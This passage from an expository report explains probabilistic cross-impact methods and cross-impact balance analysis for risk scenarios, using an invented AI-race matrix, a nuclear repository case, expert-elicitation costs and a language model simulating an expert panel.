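The lower joint probability is sometimes the more cautious choice. The chance of at least one of the two emergencies is 0.7 minus the chance of both, so it is 0.46 if the joint probability is 0.24 and 0.52 if it is 0.18. Someone planning for at least one emergency should therefore use 0.18. With many factors, nobody can tell by inspection which end of each range is the cautious one, so Salo and colleagues use an optimisation program to find it.

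### From judgements to bounds on risk

The program treats the probability of every configuration as an unknown. The town has four: both emergencies (p₁), only the flood (p₂), only the power failure (p₃) and neither (p₄). The judgements become constraints on these unknowns:

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1
p₁ + p₂ = 0.3
p₁ + p₃ = 0.4
0.18 ≤ p₁ ≤ 0.24

Suppose the damage is $10 million if both happen, $1 million for the flood alone, $2 million for the power failure alone, and nothing otherwise. The expected damage in millions of dollars is 10p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃, which simplifies to 7p₁ + 1.1 and ranges from 2.36 to 2.78. The town's precautions are sufficient if it can tolerate $3 million, but not if it can tolerate only $2 million. If the limit is $2.5 million, the judgements are too vague to decide, and the analyst has to ask the experts for narrower ranges. Salo and colleagues propose this three-way rule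 for deciding whether a system is safe.

Experts may also give a range for a single event, such as 0.2 to 0.4 for the flood. The condition that C is at most 2 then becomes

p₁ ≤ 2 × (p₁ + p₂) × (p₁ + p₃),

in which unknowns multiply one another. Such quadratic constraints are much harder to handle than sums, though commercial programs can solve problems of moderate size.

The same calculation can prevent incoherence while the experts are still answering. Before each new question, the program finds the smallest and largest answers consistent with the earlier ones. Suppose the expert has given each of the three firms a 40% chance and said that the first can't win together with either of the others. The second and third firms must then share the remaining 60% of futures, so they win together in at least 20%, and their C is at least 0.20/0.16 = 1.25. If the expert wants to answer zero, she learns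 at once that she must change one of her earlier numbers. In a completed matrix, it would be hard to tell which of several hundred answers was wrong. However, the procedure favours the experts' earliest answers, and seeing the range may influence experts who are unsure, so a low or high answer early on could affect many of the later ones.

Salo and colleagues illustrate the method with a planned nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. There are nine factors, including the strength of an earthquake, the flow of water, the size of cracks and the speed at which the concrete barriers degrade. Seven factors have two values and two have three, which gives 2⁷ × 3² = 1,152 configurations. For each configuration, the researchers had an estimate of the probability that people would receive a radiation dose above a safety threshold. They then calculated the largest overall probability of exceeding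 the threshold, using more information at each step:

| Information used | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|
| Ranges for the probability of each value | 0.576 |
| Also ranges of C for factors with a direct link | 0.571 |
| Also near-independence of six factors (C between 0.995 and 1.005) | 0.427 |

Some links in the second step were strong. A major earthquake made fast degradation of the barriers between 1.6 and 7.0 times as likely. But the earthquake had a probability of less than 1%, which limits its effect on the total, and all the links together lowered the bound by only 0.005. Nearly all the improvement came from the assumption that six factors are almost unrelated. Salo and colleagues explain that this assumption added many tight constraints. It also needs the most careful checking in a safety assessment, because an overlooked common cause would make it false, and the bound of 0.427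 could then be too low.

The authors call the numbers illustrative and stress that readers can't use them to judge the safety of Dessel. They derived the ranges from an existing Bayesian network of the repository, not from new interviews, so the example shows that the calculation works but not that experts can supply the answers. For the probabilities of single values, they used the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a sample, which leaves out the most extreme tenth. They also reported no lower bounds, so a reader can't tell how much uncertainty remains.

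An upper bound of this kind covers only the listed factors and values, because the probabilities of the configurations in the field must add up to one. Salo and colleagues provide a test for whether another factor is worth adding, but someone has to suggest the factor first. Adding a factor is unlikely to help if the damage is the same whichever value it takes, or if a factor already in the table determines its value.

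### Fitting one distribution to contradictory answers

Each whole configuration has its own unknown probability, so the computation grows with the size of the field. The repository's field has 1,152 unknowns, and a field of ten factors with five values each has 9.77 million. Each configuration also needs a damage estimate, which usually has to come from a computer model because no panel could supply so many.

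Roponen and Salo reduce the computation and make the experts' task easier. They let experts contradict themselves, then look for the joint distribution closest to the answers. For each pair of values, they compare the joint probability in the distribution with the one implied by the experts' numbers, C × P(A) × P(B), and minimise the sum of the squared differences. They think contradictions are hard to avoid. In their invented example about electricity on an island, seemingly reasonable ratios for two factors gave joint probabilities that added up to 1.014 instead of 1.

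They also add the factors one at a time. At each step, the program calculates the probability of each of the new factor's values, given only the earlier factors relevant to it. On the invented island, the amount of wind and solar power affects how much energy storage people build. Once we know that amount, knowing the amount of nuclear power doesn't change the probabilities for storage, so the program can ignore it. The result is a Bayesian network, which stores a short table for each factor instead of a list of all configurations.

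The researchers used the method to study what 3D printing could mean for the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. Eleven factors, such as printing cost, regulation and access to model files, had three possible values each, giving 177,147 configurations. Experts gave scores from −3 to 3, representing ratios from one third to three. Some scores contradicted each other. For example, they implied that unchanged growth in the global industry would make at least one of the three ranges of printing costs more likely and none less likely, which is impossible because exactly one range had to occur. The program still found a distribution, in 3.9 seconds on a laptop. When the researchers tried to fit all configurations at once, workstations ran out of memory at a few tens of thousands of configurations. The fitted distribution gave a 41% probability that printing would play no major part in supplying spare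 parts, in peace or in a crisis.

The saving depends on each factor having few relevant predecessors. In an artificial test, the same laptop took only 0.36 seconds for 121 factors, because none depended directly on more than three others. In the Finnish study, two factors each depended on six others, and those two accounted for most of the 3.9 seconds.

Pairwise judgements lack information about how three or more factors combine, and a faster calculation doesn't supply it. Roponen and Salo tested this by generating ten random joint distributions for eight factors, each covering 6,561 configurations. They calculated the exact probabilities and ratios that a perfect expert would have supplied, then tried to recover the original distributions from them. The results matched the originals on the probabilities of individual outcomes and pairs, but the full distributions differed significantly because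 the information about larger combinations was lost. They had chosen random distributions as a worst case, and real dependencies may be more regular. In *Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis*, Haapasalo tried a variant of the method that gave some scenarios significantly different joint probabilities, and judged both versions viable.

When several distributions fit the judgements equally well, Roponen and Salo's program tends to stay near its starting point, where all configurations are equally likely. For the three events that each have a probability of 0.5, it would give a 12.5% probability of all three happening together, although anything from 0 to 25% fits the judgements equally well. If a disaster requires all three, the true risk could be twice the reported one. Roponen and Salo describe how to check for this by searching the equally good distributions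 for the one that makes a chosen scenario most probable, which in this case would give 25%.

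## How does cross-impact balance analysis find scenarios that hold together?

Experts can often tell that one development would encourage another without being able to say how much more probable it would become. Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) works with this vaguer knowledge. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a scenario researcher in Stuttgart, developed it in 2001 for a study of Europe's liberalised electricity markets and published it in 2006. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) recommends it for problems that are too complicated to think through unaided but too loosely understood for a credible mathematical simulation. CIB produces a usually short list of configurations whose values support one another, without assigning them probabilities.

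### The consistency rule

Experts judge how each value in the table would affect each value of every other factor. The usual scale runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no effect. To test a configuration, the analyst calculates the support for each value in the table by adding up the effects of the configuration's values on it.

In symbols, let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the judgement of how value k of factor i affects value l of factor j. In a configuration z, where factor i has the value zᵢ, the support for value l of factor j is

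Sⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l),

and the configuration is consistent if, for every factor j and every value l of that factor,

Sⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ Sⱼ(l).

A scenario holds together when no factor would gain support by switching to another value while the rest stay as they are, even if another value would have equal support. Weimer-Jehle's book draws an analogy with the Nash equilibrium in game theory, in which no player can do better by changing only her own move. A computer can test every configuration in a field of a few million. Nearly all published studies use ScenarioWizard, a free program that ZIRIUS maintains.

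Most analysts make a value's effects on any one factor add up to zero, so that whatever promotes strong oversight by 2 also hinders weak oversight by 2. Weimer-Jehle (2009) proves in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* that this convention doesn't affect the result. Adding the same number to a value's effects on all of a factor's alternatives raises their support equally, so "+4 and 0" is the same judgement as "+2 and −2". Doubling every number in the matrix doesn't change the list of scenarios either, so a panel that exaggerates evenly gets the same scenarios as a more restrained one.

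### Eight futures for an AI race

Suppose the race between AI developers can be cooperative or competitive, government oversight strong or weak, and incidents few or many. In the invented judgements below, each row shows how one value affects the values in the columns.

| | Cooperative | Competitive | Strong | Weak | Few | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | | | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
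| Competitive | | | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong | 0 | 0 | | | +2 | −2 |
| Weak | 0 | 0 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Few | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Many | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |

The reasoning is that cooperative developers will accept strong oversight, which prevents incidents. Many incidents alarm both groups, so governments supervise more and developers cooperate a little, while a quiet period makes governments complacent.

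In the configuration "competitive, weak, many", weak oversight receives +2 from competition and −1 from many incidents, so its support is +1, compared with −1 for strong oversight. Many incidents receives +2 from weak oversight. But many incidents also contributes +1 to cooperation and −1 to competition, so the configuration fails because cooperation has more support than competition.

Each cell in the next table gives the support for the configuration's own value, then the support for the alternative. The last column gives the largest shortfall, meaning the most by which any alternative's support exceeds that of the configuration's own value.

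| Configuration | Race | Oversight | Incidents | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, strong, few | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | +2 / −2 | none (kept) |
| Cooperative, strong, many | +1 / −1 | +3 / −3 | −2 / +2 | 4 |
| Cooperative, weak, few | 0 / 0 | −1 / +1 | −2 / +2 | 4 |
| Cooperative, weak, many | +1 / −1 | −3 / +3 | +2 / −2 | 6 |
| Competitive, strong, few | 0 / 0 | −3 / +3 | +2 / −2 | 6 |
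| Competitive, strong, many | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | −2 / +2 | 4 |
| Competitive, weak, few | 0 / 0 | +3 / −3 | −2 / +2 | 4 |
| Competitive, weak, many | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | +2 / −2 | 2 |

Only "cooperative, strong, few" survives. Suppose a panel member objects that incidents make rivals blame each other as often as they bring them together, and the group sets the effect of many incidents on the race to 0. The race is then tied in "competitive, weak, many", so that configuration survives too. Whether the list includes the most dangerous of the eight futures therefore depends on a judgement of size 1, the weakest on the scale.

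A zero can mean something other than "no effect". *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) used CIB to study how the world's political, economic and natural systems might look in 2040. The study also entered a zero where opposing influences roughly cancelled out, or where influences were too uncertain to judge. Under that convention, a team that had no idea how incidents affect the race would list the dangerous future, but a team that thought incidents helped slightly would not. The study also used larger numbers to express greater confidence in an influence, not greater strength. Adding such numbers up seems hard to justify, since being sure of three tiny effects is no reason to expect a large one.

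All eight futures are possible, so a cross-consistency assessment, which checks only whether values can coexist, would have kept them all. CIB is much stricter and removes seven, because something in each would push it towards another future.

Adding up influences can handle a case that judging pairs for consistency cannot, that of the developer whose ten engineers were enough for any two safety jobs but not for all three. Suppose that each job the developer does counts −1 for doing another (and +1 for not doing it), while each job it leaves undone counts +2 for doing another (and −2 for not doing it). If it does all three jobs, doing each one has a support of −2, against +2 for not doing it, so the configuration fails. The three configurations with exactly two jobs survive. CIB also deletes the four in which the developer does one job or none, although ten engineers could easily manage them.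 Leaving most of the engineers idle would be foolish, but a risk analyst needs those cases because developers sometimes make foolish choices.

### Succession, and futures that never settle

When a configuration fails, the analyst can find out where its influences lead. In a procedure called succession, she switches every failing factor to its best-supported value and tests the result. The switch may upset other factors, so she repeats this until nothing changes. If tied factors keep their values, succession with the original judgements leads from "competitive, strong, few" through these stages:

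1. competitive, strong, few
2. competitive, weak, few
3. competitive, weak, many
4. cooperative, weak, many
5. cooperative, strong, many
6. cooperative, strong, few

All eight configurations end at "cooperative, strong, few". A survivor's weight is the number of configurations that end at it, including itself, so the weight here is 8. If many incidents have no effect on the race, each of the two survivors has a weight of 4.

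The most dangerous future is the third stage on this path. The stages have no dates and need not match the order of real events. But if they do, the world goes through a period of competition, weak oversight and many incidents before the incidents lead the developers to cooperate. CIB leaves that period off the list because it wouldn't last, but one of the incidents could still be irreversible.

Succession also reveals indirect effects. Weimer-Jehle describes five acquaintances who each approve of a proposal, reject it or don't care, and who influence one another's opinions. From one arbitrary starting point, the group reaches a consistent configuration after five rounds of switching. Only two of the 243 configurations are consistent, and in both of them Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly. This would be difficult to see from the matrix alone.

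Sometimes succession never reaches a consistent configuration. Suppose the group decides that a quiet period also encourages developers to compete, and gives "few incidents" an effect of −1 on cooperation and +1 on competition. Now "cooperative, strong, few" is inconsistent too, so no consistent configuration remains. Succession goes through the same six stages as before, but from the last one it returns to "competitive, strong, few" and starts again, forming a cycle. Weimer-Jehle proves that every matrix has at least one consistent configuration or one cycle, since succession moves among a finite number of configurations and must eventually repeat one.

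Cycles depend partly on the rule the analyst uses to switch factors. The two configurations outside the cycle of six are "cooperative, weak, few" and "competitive, strong, many". If all failing factors switch at once, these two alternate forever. If only the factor with the largest shortfall switches, both lead into the cycle of six. Weimer-Jehle describes four switching rules, which always lead to the same consistent configurations but can give different cycles and weights.

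He also shows that at least one configuration is consistent whenever A promotes B exactly as much as B promotes A, for every pair of values. The proof adds up the support for all the values in a configuration. Each time the analyst switches the factor with the largest shortfall, the total rises by twice that shortfall. The total can't rise forever, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a consistent configuration.

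If A instead promotes B exactly as much as B hinders A, there is usually no consistent configuration. For example, suppose a building has a north gate and a south gate, a guard who goes where the thief is, and a thief who goes where the guard isn't. All four configurations are inconsistent, because either the guard or the thief would always do better to move. The judgements are still reasonable, though, and one of the four configurations occurs every night.

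### Letting in slightly inconsistent futures

An analyst who finds the rule too strict can relax it by keeping every configuration whose inconsistency is within a chosen limit. Weimer-Jehle defines a configuration's inconsistency as its largest shortfall. With the original judgements about the AI race, a limit of 2 adds "competitive, weak, many", a limit of 4 keeps six configurations, and a limit of 6 keeps all eight. A limit of 1 adds nothing, because every shortfall in this matrix is even.

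One reason to relax the rule is that experts make small mistakes. Changing an effect from +1 and −1 to 0 and 0 moves the difference between two alternatives by 2, so a limit of 2 allows for one misjudgement of that size. In larger tables, more judgements go into each sum and their errors can add up, so Weimer-Jehle makes the size of a significant inconsistency depend on the number of factors. The right limit also depends on the scale. If a panel doubles all its numbers, the consistent configurations stay the same, but every shortfall doubles and a limit of 2 no longer admits the dangerous future.

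CIB can also relax the rule by degrees and rank all the futures by how self-consistent they are, as Schweizer points out in *Reflections on cross-impact balances*. In the AI example, the ranking would have been more useful to a risk analyst than the list, since the future she should worry about most comes second out of eight. SEI's *Large scale scenarios as boundary conditions* describes a variant that looks for global states that remain stable under small disturbances from local and regional activity. That suits a planner who needs a dependable background for local scenarios, but it doesn't help anyone looking for overlooked dangers.

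Ties like the one in the AI example also occur in large studies. Homer-Dixon and colleagues used 11 factors with 45 values in total and made more than 1,800 judgements. Of the 4.05 million possible configurations, 11 are fully consistent. Four of these form two pairs, and the scenarios in each pair differ only in whether the world warms by 2.5 to 4 degrees or by more than 4. All the support for a climate value comes from the other ten factors, which are identical within each pair, so the two climate values must be exactly tied. All four scenarios include continued dependence on fossil fuels, so if the team had scored the effect of that dependence on warming of more than 4 degrees one point higher, two of the four would no longer have been consistent.

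Each lost scenario would have left a very similar one behind, so the general picture would hardly have changed. But someone planning flood defences would have seen one possible climate instead of two. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect the errors in their judgements to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out. That gives some protection when one value scores well above the others, but in a tie any remaining error decides the result. The researchers plan to publish the matrix so that others can enter their own numbers, which is a good way to find out how many of the 11 scenarios depend on ties.

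### Three survivors out of 324

Salo and colleagues think the consistency rule is far too restrictive for assessing risk. One of their exhibits is Weimer-Jehle's own example from 2006, a matrix about the price of oil. It has four factors with three values and one with four, which makes 324 configurations, and three of them survive. Other fields shrink just as drastically:

| Subject | Configurations | Fully consistent |
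|---|---|---|
| Opinions of five acquaintances | 243 | 2 |
| Price of oil | 324 | 3 |
| "Somewhereland", an invented country in Weimer-Jehle's book | 486 | 10 |
| The world in 2040 | 4,050,000 | 11 |

Three configurations can't include all four values of the largest factor in the oil matrix, and they contain at most 30 of its 102 pairs of values. Salo and colleagues think the purpose should be a comprehensive set of scenarios, and by that standard these three are a very poor set.

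Salo and colleagues also construct two matrices with no consistent configuration, one with nine possible configurations and one with 27. In the larger matrix, the values of each factor have a natural order and the influences rise or fall steadily along it, so erratic numbers can't explain the empty result. They concede that the numbers are hypothetical and that an empty result may come from inconsistent judgements, but object that CIB gives experts no structured guidance to prevent such judgements as they are made. Weimer-Jehle had already shown in 2009 that some matrices have no consistent configuration, so the new examples don't contradict him. They also don't show how often real panels produce such a matrix.

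There appears to be no published reply to this criticism, but Weimer-Jehle's later book contains most of an answer. He describes a consistent scenario as a "self-stabilizing trend network" and says that the list of scenarios may be long or short, varied or monotonous, regardless of what the user hoped for. If the experts are right about the oil market, it could settle in three states, and the method is meant to eliminate the other 321. For users left with too few scenarios, he relaxes the consistency rule to a limit of 1, using the same oil matrix as an example.

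A short list does not seem to be a defect if the question is where a system could settle. But that question matters only if the factors settle within the period of interest and the harm comes from states that last. A bank run or a laboratory accident, for example, can do its damage in a week. Weimer-Jehle includes the assumption of stable trends among the method's limitations.

An empty result can come from faulty judgements, but it can also come from sound ones, as the guard and thief example shows. It therefore makes sense to look at the cycle next. In the AI example, the cycle is believable. A quiet period leads to competition and lax oversight, and the resulting incidents lead back to cooperation. An analyst who finds this plausible should keep the judgements and study all six stages. If nobody can explain why one stage would lead to the next, the group should revisit its judgements.

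Salo and colleagues' argument that a few selected scenarios may understate the total risk is harder to answer. They grant that an analyst could add dangerous configurations and make some allowance for the rest, but they object that CIB offers no theory that the analyst or a regulator could use to check whether the allowance was large enough. Roponen and Salo are less critical of methods without probabilities. They consider these methods easy to use and well suited to exploration, but impossible to combine with probabilistic risk analysis.

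Some users of CIB still try to get probabilities from it. *Polycrisis Core Model* calls its 11 surviving scenarios "the world's most probable futures" because they are stable and persistent. Nine of them describe similar forms of decline and together attract more than three million configurations, while the one very good future attracts about ten thousand. These weights count the starting configurations that lead to each scenario, so reading them as probabilities assumes that the world is equally likely to start from any configuration. The weights also depend on the switching rule and on how finely the analyst divides the factors.

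The AI example shows how much the division matters. When many incidents have no effect on the race, the cooperative and competitive survivors each attract four of the eight configurations. Suppose the analyst divides "competitive" into "competition between companies" and "competition between states", with the same effects on everything else. Eight of the resulting twelve configurations end in a competitive future, so the competitive share rises from a half to two thirds although no judgement has changed. To get probabilities, an analyst needs further assumptions or a different version of the method, such as the probabilistic CIB that *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies to the judgements of simulated experts.

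## Who makes the pairwise judgements, and can they be trusted?

In the invented AI race, a single judgement of size 1 decided whether the most dangerous future was on the list. Real matrices contain hundreds or thousands of such numbers, and most of them cannot be looked up. Weimer-Jehle lists as one limitation of CIB that it studies mental models of reality, not reality itself. Morphological analysis has the same limitation wherever a group rejects a pair because of how it thinks the world works.

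### What it costs to fill a matrix

An analyst can fill in the matrix herself, take the judgements from published literature, send experts a questionnaire, interview them one by one, or bring them together in a workshop. The Cascade Institute accepts literature reviews, expert consultations and "experienced estimation" as sources.

*Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis* (Stankov, Useche and colleagues, 2021) describes an interview about eleven factors that affect health in Latin American cities, each with the values "low" and "high". The standard CIB question asks the expert to imagine that she knows only one thing about a city, such as that car use is high. She then judges whether the direct influence of car use would lead her to expect low physical activity or the opposite, and how strongly. Experts tire of answering this repeatedly, so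 the interviewer first asks whether one factor directly influences the other, and enters zeros if the expert says no. Otherwise the expert picks the graph that best shows the relationship, and the interviewer puts her choice into words so that she can correct it. One graph replaces two ratings, so the 110 ordered pairs of factors need at most 110 graphs instead of 220 ratings. The researchers piloted the questionnaire on six people but did not compare its answers with those to the standard question.

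The word "direct" matters because CIB adds up influences. Suppose an expert thinks that car use causes chronic disease only by reducing physical activity. The matrix already has an entry for each of those two steps. If she also enters an effect of car use on disease, CIB counts the same influence twice.

Literature coding spares the experts some of this work. Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026), in *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, took coefficients from 81 articles about why people adopt renewable energy and used them to find the most critical factors. Where articles disagreed about a link, they kept the highest coefficient. This makes links look stronger than they are, since a link that five studies estimated at between 0.1 and 0.4 would be entered as 0.4. They then recruited experts for an online survey through a post on X. That is quick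 and cheap, but it gives the analyst less control over who answers than choosing the experts directly. They calculate that ten factors require 90 judgements, but this counts only one judgement for each ordered pair of factors. If each factor has two values, the matrix has 360 cells, and 180 judgements remain even if opposite effects are filled in automatically.

For the time each judgement takes, there are figures from a small experiment. Lyly (2020), in *Eliciting Expert Judgements for Probabilistic Cross-Impact Assessment*, asked five students about the risk that the COVID-19 pandemic would delay their fellow students' graduation. Each student estimated 82 quantities, 62 of them relations between pairs of values. The first round took 83 minutes on average, or about one minute per quantity. At that speed, a CIB matrix takes one expert this long:

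| Factors and values | Cells | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 factors, 2 values each | 360 | 6 |
| 10 factors, 3 values each | 810 | 13.5 |
| 15 factors, 3 values each | 1,890 | 31.5 |
| 10 factors, 5 values each | 2,250 | 37.5 |

Five experts who each fill in the third matrix spend almost 160 hours between them. In a workshop, where people discuss their answers, one minute per cell is probably too little. The students needed about 100 minutes over both rounds. At that rate, a study ten times as large would take each expert more than 16 hours, although Lyly expects 8 to 10. The students also found the work harder as time went on and had to take breaks.

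Analysts can divide the matrix among experts by field, but each judgement then depends on fewer people. They can also reduce the number of factors first. *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices* proposes two stages, in which experts establish the main causal relationships before they judge the most important factors in detail. This saves much work, but a factor dropped in the first stage is missing from every configuration.

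### How good are the answers?

Nobody can yet check a judgement about 2050, so Lyly's students also answered 16 questions with known answers, half about single quantities and half about relations between pairs. The idea comes from Cooke's Classical Model, which gives more weight to people who do well on such questions.

The students did worse on relations than on single quantities, although the test for relations was more lenient. To count as well calibrated, a student needed ranges that contained the true answer 90% of the time for single quantities, but only 60% for relations. If Lyly had applied the 90% standard to relations too, only two of the five would have qualified. The students' pooled answers about the pandemic were also incoherent at first, and Lyly had to widen the ranges for two of the six pairs of factors before any joint distribution would fit. Some of the final ranges carried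 almost no information. In one, a critical phase of the pandemic made a mixture of online and classroom teaching between 0.30 and 1.40 times as likely, which could mean much less likely or somewhat more likely.

A test of five third-year students, with eight questions of each kind, can't show how good professional forecasters are. Still, the result is what one would expect if relations are harder to judge than single events, and it's a problem for cross-impact methods, which need far more judgements about relations than about single events.

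Tests of whether the same people would give the same answers again seem to be rare. They would require giving people the same matrix some months later without showing them any earlier answers. Lyly held a second round, but first told the students in which direction, and roughly how far, the others' answers differed from theirs. The new answers were more consistent, but the students may have corrected mistakes or only moved towards each other.

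### When experts disagree

Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, warn against relying on a single expert and against forcing consensus, and recommend structured procedures such as Delphi. Burgman and Wintle describe general agreement that structured group work can reduce bias, but continuing disagreement about how experts should interact and whether better-calibrated experts should get more weight.

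The simplest way to combine several matrices is to average them, but this can produce a matrix that none of the experts believes. Suppose two experts consider a future with cooperative AI developers and strong government oversight. The first thinks cooperation strongly promotes oversight (+3), but strong oversight slightly undermines cooperation (−1) because companies stop bothering with voluntary agreements. The second thinks strong oversight strongly promotes cooperation (+3), but cooperation slightly hinders oversight (−1) because governments see no need to step in.

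| | Effect of cooperation on strong oversight | Effect of strong oversight on cooperation | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | +3 | −1 | no |
| Second expert | −1 | +3 | no |
| Average | +1 | +1 | yes |

If each value's effect on the alternative is the same number with the opposite sign, both experts think that this future would not last, but the averaged matrix still lists it. The reason for listing it would be that cooperation and oversight weakly reinforce each other, which both experts reject.

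Averaging the experts' matrices can't remove a future that every matrix supports. If the chosen value has at least as much support as each alternative in every matrix, it also does in the average. But averaging can remove a future that only a minority of experts support, which may be the one a risk analyst most needs to know about.

Majority voting on pairs causes a similar problem in morphological analysis. Suppose three experts all consider a configuration of three values impossible, each because of a different pair. Two of the three experts then accept each pair, so the configuration is kept although nobody thinks it can happen. For someone listing risks, majority voting is still better than deleting a pair as soon as one expert rejects it.

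Whether to average depends on why the experts disagree. If they share a theory and their numbers differ only through carelessness, the average is probably better than any single matrix. If they have different theories, as in the example, it makes more sense to calculate the scenarios separately from each expert's matrix. Weimer-Jehle's book includes such an "ensemble evaluation", in which the analyst can set a quorum, the minimum number of matrices that must support a scenario. A risk analyst should set the quorum at one and record whose matrix each scenario came from.

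### Which entries matter

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which proposes cross-impact analysis for particularly important decisions at AI companies, recommends observing how the experts' opinions affect the matrix and the scenarios. A simple way to do this is to change one judgement at a time. The invented matrix for the AI race contains twelve judgements, if an effect on one outcome and the opposite effect on its alternative count as one. Raising and lowering each by one point gives 24 variants of the matrix.

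In 20 of them, "cooperative, strong, few" is still the only combination that survives. In two, the dangerous future "competitive, weak, many" also survives. One of these is the case already described, in which many incidents no longer make developers cooperate. In the other, weak oversight slightly encourages competition. In the remaining two, no combination survives, because strong oversight slightly encourages competition in one and a quiet period does so in the other.

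All four changes concern influences on the race, where support for the alternatives is tied or nearly tied. Changing "strong oversight prevents incidents" from 2 to 1 or 3 doesn't affect the list, though a workshop could easily spend half an hour on it. Three of the four sensitive entries were zeros, which a group is likely to pass over quickly. With a filter question like that of Stankov and colleagues, the group would have skipped two of them once somebody answered that oversight doesn't directly influence the race.

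It therefore makes sense to fill in the matrix quickly, find the entries that change the list when altered, and spend the experts' remaining time on those. A matrix of 1,890 cells needs 3,780 recalculations, which a computer should do. Changing one entry at a time misses cases where several small errors together change the list.

### One model in the role of five experts

A language model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (spring 2026) describes a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050 in which a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, supplied all the judgements. The model simulated five experts, one each on policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context.

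In the simulated workshop, the experts first agreed on the scope. They then chose 15 factors, including policy stringency, the role of hydrogen and public acceptance. Their instructions included a catalogue of factors as a starting point, but they were free to add others. They gave each factor three values, such as "low", "medium" and "high", which makes about 14.3 million configurations. Next they gave every cell of the matrix a score from −3 to 3 and a confidence level from 1 to 5. Finally they chose a starting configuration for 2025, forbidden combinations and some rules for change over time. They were instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly, but every discussion had to end in one agreed answer. The transcripts of this and two later workshops run to more than 250,000 words, so a reader can look up the reasons for any number.

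The researchers then simulated 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, with three kinds of random variation:

- Each score varied around the agreed number, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the highest confidence and 1.5 at the lowest. This uncertainty grew by half between 2025 and 2050.
- "Structural shocks", with a standard deviation of 0.30, changed the entries of the matrix again in every period, to imitate errors in the judgements.
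- "Dynamic shocks" left the matrix alone and changed the support for individual values. They partly carried over from one period to the next, as the effects of a real disturbance might.

Some factors, among them policy stringency and public acceptance, also moved at random between periods, with probabilities that the simulated experts had chosen.

Over time, more of the paths came into line with Germany's goal of net-zero emissions. A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders such as industry, labour and consumers, compared four paths and chose one in which hydrogen plays a limited role. Three more simulated experts turned this path into numbers for energy models. In it, climate policy tightens only in 2045 and public acceptance falls at the end, both because of the random movements rather than the matrix.

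Before the stakeholders compared any paths, a screening step removed those with implausible patterns, such as "backsliding after improvement". The instructions also favoured paths that reach net zero by 2050. These choices may suit a government that wants a plan, but a risk analyst would want to see paths that backslide. The procedure does add two to four extreme cases for 2050.

The researchers did not compare the simulated panel with a human one, so the study shows that a model can produce a complete matrix and give reasons for it, but not that the matrix resembles what energy experts would have written. They define robustness as the share of runs in which a scenario stays consistent after the matrix has changed, but do not report this share for any scenario. They acknowledge that consistent scenarios can still contain contradictions when read as a story, and recommend that people check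 the results.

The 10,000 runs with random shocks are a limited test because they all start from one matrix, and the simulated experts themselves set the confidence levels and the size of the structural shocks. If the model is overconfident, the shocks will be too small. In the matrix for the AI race, independent, normally distributed shocks with a standard deviation of 0.30 would make the dangerous future consistent less than once in 2,000 runs. Yet one panel member's reasonable objection was enough to add that future to the list of consistent futures.

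Independent errors also largely cancel out, whereas shared errors add up. In the German matrix, the support for each value is a sum of 14 entries. Independent errors of 0.3 give that sum a typical error of 0.3 × √14, or about 1.1. But if the model tends to rate everything that favours net zero 0.3 too high, the error is 0.3 × 14 = 4.2.

Adding more simulated experts doesn't solve this problem. If each expert's error has a standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation ρ, the average of n experts has an error of

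σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

For five independent experts, this comes to 0.45σ. If the correlation is 0.8, it is 0.92σ, and even a thousand experts would lower it only to 0.89σ. Nobody has measured the correlation for this panel, but it is probably high because one model with the same training plays all five roles. Human experts who have read the same journals share errors too. The researchers mention that different models could play the different experts, which should help to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

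Using a model does make it practical to repeat the work. The researchers say their procedure can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. An analyst could have a model fill in the same matrix fifty times, with the questions in a different order, and see which entries change. She could also rerun the workshop without the catalogue to see whether other factors come up. But answers that stay the same across all fifty runs may still be wrong. To check them, she needs questions with known answers, like the ones Lyly gave the students, or a human panel that fills in the same matrix without seeing the model's answers.

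## How are millions of combinations cut to a few, and what is lost?

A field of ten factors with five values each may still hold nearly 100,000 configurations after a group has ruled out some pairs of values. According to Salo and colleagues, scenario studies for companies and governments typically end with between four and eight scenarios, because experts have limited time to develop them and decision makers have limited time to absorb them. The rule for choosing the final scenarios also determines which futures go unexamined.

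The most common rule uses only two factors. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, call it the deductive method. The group picks the two factors it considers most important and uncertain, takes the two extremes of each, and writes a scenario for each of the four combinations. One study of the New England landscape crossed local or global connections with low or high innovation in the use of natural resources. The method is quick, and the scenarios certainly differ from one another, but the group fills in the remaining factors by intuition. In the ten-factor field, this means brainstorming eight factors and looking at only one of the 390,625 configurations that fit each combination.

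### Ranking by average consistency

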